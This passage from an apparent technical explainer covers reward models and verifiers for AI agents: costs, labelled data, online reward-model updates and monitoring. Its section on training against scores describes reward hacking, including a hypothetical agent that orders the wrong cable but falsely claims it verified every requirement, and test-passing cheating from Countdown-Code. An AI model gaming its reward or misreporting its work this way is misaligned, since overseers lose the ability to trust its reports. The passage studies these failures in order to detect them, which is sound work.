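Most of the benefit of expected scores may come from avoiding ties. In one experiment, GPT-5.5's whole-number scores put the better trajectory ahead in 74.9% of pairs and tied in 10.9%. Passing GPT-5.5's reasoning to Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose score probabilities are available for computing expected scores, raised accuracy to 80.1% and removed the ties. But the test counted ties as errors, and breaking them at random would have given the whole-number scores about 80.4%. On one difficult pair of database runs, expected scores did better than random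 tie-breaking would have. Gemini 2.5 Flash tied the two runs in 88 of 100 evaluations with whole-number scores from 1 to 5, while expected scores on the 20-level scale ranked them correctly in 77.

The results in other domains are encouraging. On MedAgentBench, which tests agents in a simulated medical records system, choosing among five attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 raised the success rate from 70.2% to 73.3%. On 500 pairs of robot videos, the verifier identified which robot had made more progress 87.4% of the time. RoboReward-8B, a reward model trained on about 45,000 robot episodes, scored 81.4%, and Robometer-4B, trained on about a million comparisons, scored 78.8%. However, the verifier ran on a 35-billion-parameter model and evaluated each pair eight times. With one evaluation it scored 81.5%, about the same as the smaller RoboReward-8B. Using expected scores with RoboReward-8B also reduced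 its average error against human ratings from 1.11 to 0.72, so a developer can combine the two approaches.

The baseline needs score probabilities, which some companies don't release for their models. Kwok and colleagues tested the scores as a reward for reinforcement learning only in single-turn settings, so their results are little evidence of how well the scores would work on long agent tasks. The score also tends to rise during failed runs, so a rising score is weak evidence that an unfinished run is going well. Its correlation with the order of the steps was 0.77 in failed runs and 0.85 in successful ones.

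### When labelled data is still worth buying

Cost is the clearest reason to train a reward model. OS-Shepherd-35B, in the last row, is a reward model that Sun and colleagues trained.

| Judge | All OSReward cases | Hard cases | Cost of judging all 1,019 trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.7% | 69.7% | about $100 |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.5% | 67.3% | $45 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.0% | 57.0% | under $3 |
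| OS-Shepherd-35B | 85.6% | 62.7% | 30 to 60 times less than frontier judges |

Reinforcement learning requires many more scores. A run with 500 updates, 128 tasks per update and eight attempts per task produces 512,000 trajectories. Scoring them with Claude Opus 4.8 at ten cents each would cost about $50,000, while a reward model at a thirtieth of the price would cost about $1,700. Kwok and colleagues' full procedure is also expensive because it uses three criteria and eight repetitions, which makes 24 evaluations per comparison. If the developer only needs to choose among a few thousand attempts, labelling data and training a model will probably cost more than it saves.

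Labelled data is also valuable where a general model lacks the necessary evidence or knowledge. Executable checks can provide labels based on file contents or hidden tests that no judge sees. A reward model trained on these labels can learn which visible signs go with success, but it can't recover a fact that leaves no trace in its input. SWE-RM, a coding reward model trained on test results, improved best-of-32 by 7.6 points on SWE-bench Verified. That is more than Kwok and colleagues' 2.1 points, but the agents and numbers of attempts differed too much for a fair comparison.

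A third use is to make a small model good enough to run on one's own hardware. On the hard OSReward cases, the untrained Qwen3-VL-235B accepted nearly everything and caught 2.5% of failures. OS-Shepherd-9B caught 57.6% of them while recognising two thirds of the successes. The underlying models differ, so training may not explain the whole gap.

Sun and colleagues got these labels from strong judges rather than people. They collected over 320,000 verdicts and kept only trajectories on which the verdicts nearly all agreed. This yielded almost 100,000 training examples, with trajectories from five model families and several kinds of scaffold. Labelling the 1,019 test trajectories by hand took about 800 hours, or 47 minutes each. Human time is therefore better spent on the test set and on cases where the judges disagree, since the agreement filter removes those cases from the training data.

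Before buying more labels, a developer can test the untrained verifier on a few hundred labelled pairs from the target domain. If its within-task accuracy is good enough and its cost is acceptable, the developer doesn't need more labels. If it fails on particular kinds of task, the developer can limit new labels to those.

### What happens when an agent trains against the scores

A reward model that does well on a fixed test can still fail in reinforcement learning, because training changes the trajectories it has to judge. The agent repeats whatever scores well, including failures that the reward model mistakes for successes. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines reward hacking as behaviour that maximises a substitute reward while degrading or bypassing the real objective.

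Suppose that half of an agent's attempts succeed and score 0.90, and 49% are ordinary failures that score 0.10. In the last 1%, the agent orders the wrong cable but ends with a detailed claim that it verified every requirement, and the reward model gives these attempts 0.95. The model's AUROC is 0.98, which would pass almost any test. In a simple model of reinforcement learning, training multiplies the share of each kind of attempt by exp(λ × score), where λ measures how strongly training has favoured high scores, and then rescales the shares to add up to 100%:

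| λ | Successes | Ordinary failures | False claims | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 49% | 1% | 0.51 |
| 20 | 95% | 0% | 5% | 0.90 |
| 60 | 71% | 0% | 29% | 0.91 |
| 100 | 25% | 0% | 75% | 0.94 |

Training helps at first because it removes ordinary failures. Once they are gone, the agent makes more false claims because they score slightly higher, and success falls while the average score continues to rise. Real training is less tidy, and an agent may also discover exploits that it never used at the start.

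The same pattern can occur without training. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes a proof that performance often rises and then falls as a developer relies more on an imperfect reward to select a model's outputs. With Cobbe and colleagues' mathematics verifier, performance fell when they sampled more than about 400 solutions. According to *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), an evaluator's score can also keep rising while quality falls when a model repeatedly revises its work in response to that evaluator.

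Using a reward model to filter training data carries a related risk. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses number puzzles in which a model can pass the tests without solving the problem, and measures the two outcomes separately. When only 1% of the fine-tuning examples contained such cheating, models learned it, and it resurfaced during later reinforcement learning. A reward model that lets a few exploits through the filter can therefore lead to cheating even if the developer never trains directly on its scores.

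### Updating the reward model with the agent

The natural remedy is to train the reward model on what the agent does now. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Online Process Reward Learning for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, do this at every training step. Their method, OPRL, has four stages:

1. The current agent attempts each task several times, normally eight.
2. An executable check or a model judge scores the attempts, and the program forms pairs of better and worse ones.
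3. The reward model takes one training step on these pairs.
4. The updated reward model scores each action, and the agent trains on these step rewards together with the outcome rewards.

OPRL's reward model scores actions the same way as AgentRM's outcome-trained version, except that the reference model is the agent's previous version rather than a frozen copy. The step rewards add up to a score for the whole trajectory, and the reward model trains on each pair of trajectories with the Bradley–Terry loss. The next training step uses new trajectories, so the reward model keeps learning from the agent's current mistakes. The pairs require no extra rollouts because the agent trains on the same trajectories.

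On WebShop, the same reinforcement learning algorithm reached a success rate of 77.4% with outcome rewards alone and 86.5% with OPRL, averaged over three runs. On VisualSokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, the rates were 86.3% and 91.7%. OPRL's lead over GiGPO, which also gives credit to individual steps, was smaller on WebShop (86.5% against 84.1%) and within the variation between runs. These figures use the best validation score from each run, so they may be slightly high.

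In SOTOPIA, where agents pursue private goals in conversation, scores rose slightly, from 6.68 to 7.16 on a ten-point scale. This is an increase of 7%, though Liu and colleagues report an increase of up to 48% from these scores.

None of these comparisons includes the same reward model without updates, so they don't show how much of the gain came from renewal. The gain could have come mainly from using step rewards. The case for renewal therefore rests mostly on the argument that a fixed model will misjudge actions it has never seen.

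Renewal also depends on accurate labels. On WebShop and VisualSokoban, the environment reports whether the agent succeeded, so an exploit is labeled as the rejected response in the new pairs. If the labels come from a model judge that the exploit also fools, renewal will teach the reward model to prefer the exploit.

Most developers can't label every trajectory. A sensible plan is to pause after a fixed number of updates, sample trajectories from the current agent, and check a random subset as well as some of those with the highest scores. The highest-scoring trajectories are the most likely to contain exploits, and the random subset gives an estimate of how common exploits are. If 5% of trajectories contain an exploit, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one.

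The developer then adds these trajectories to the old data and retrains the reward model. Keeping the old data helps the model continue to reject ordinary failures, which a well-trained agent rarely produces. After retraining, the developer should test the model separately on the original held-out tasks and on fresh trajectories kept out of the new training data.

### Signs of trouble

The clearest warning sign is that the average reward rises while the rate of checked success stays flat or falls. In the example above, the average score rises from 0.90 to 0.94 as success falls from 95% to 25%. To notice this, the developer needs a set of tasks that can be checked reliably, and the results on those tasks must never enter training. With 200 independent attempts, the margin of error on a success rate near 50% is about 7 percentage points, so the developer should look for a trend over several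 measurements. The developer should keep the version of the agent with the highest checked success rate, even if a later version earns more reward.

Worsening calibration can give an earlier warning. To check calibration, the developer groups fresh trajectories by score and compares each group's average score with its actual success rate. In the example, 98% of the attempts that score 0.90 or more succeed at the start. By the third row, 71% do, although the group's average score has barely changed.

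Calibration errors can arise because the agent has improved, as well as because it has found an exploit. If the agent improves, more trajectories succeed than the scores predict, and the developer can adjust the scores for the new success rate. The dangerous change is when high-scoring trajectories fail more often than before. Reading a few of these failures usually shows whether they share a trick or the agent has moved on to harder tasks.

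Within-task AUROC on fresh attempts is another useful check, but it becomes less reliable as the agent improves, because fewer tasks have both successes and failures. The developer can add harder tasks to keep both outcomes in the test.
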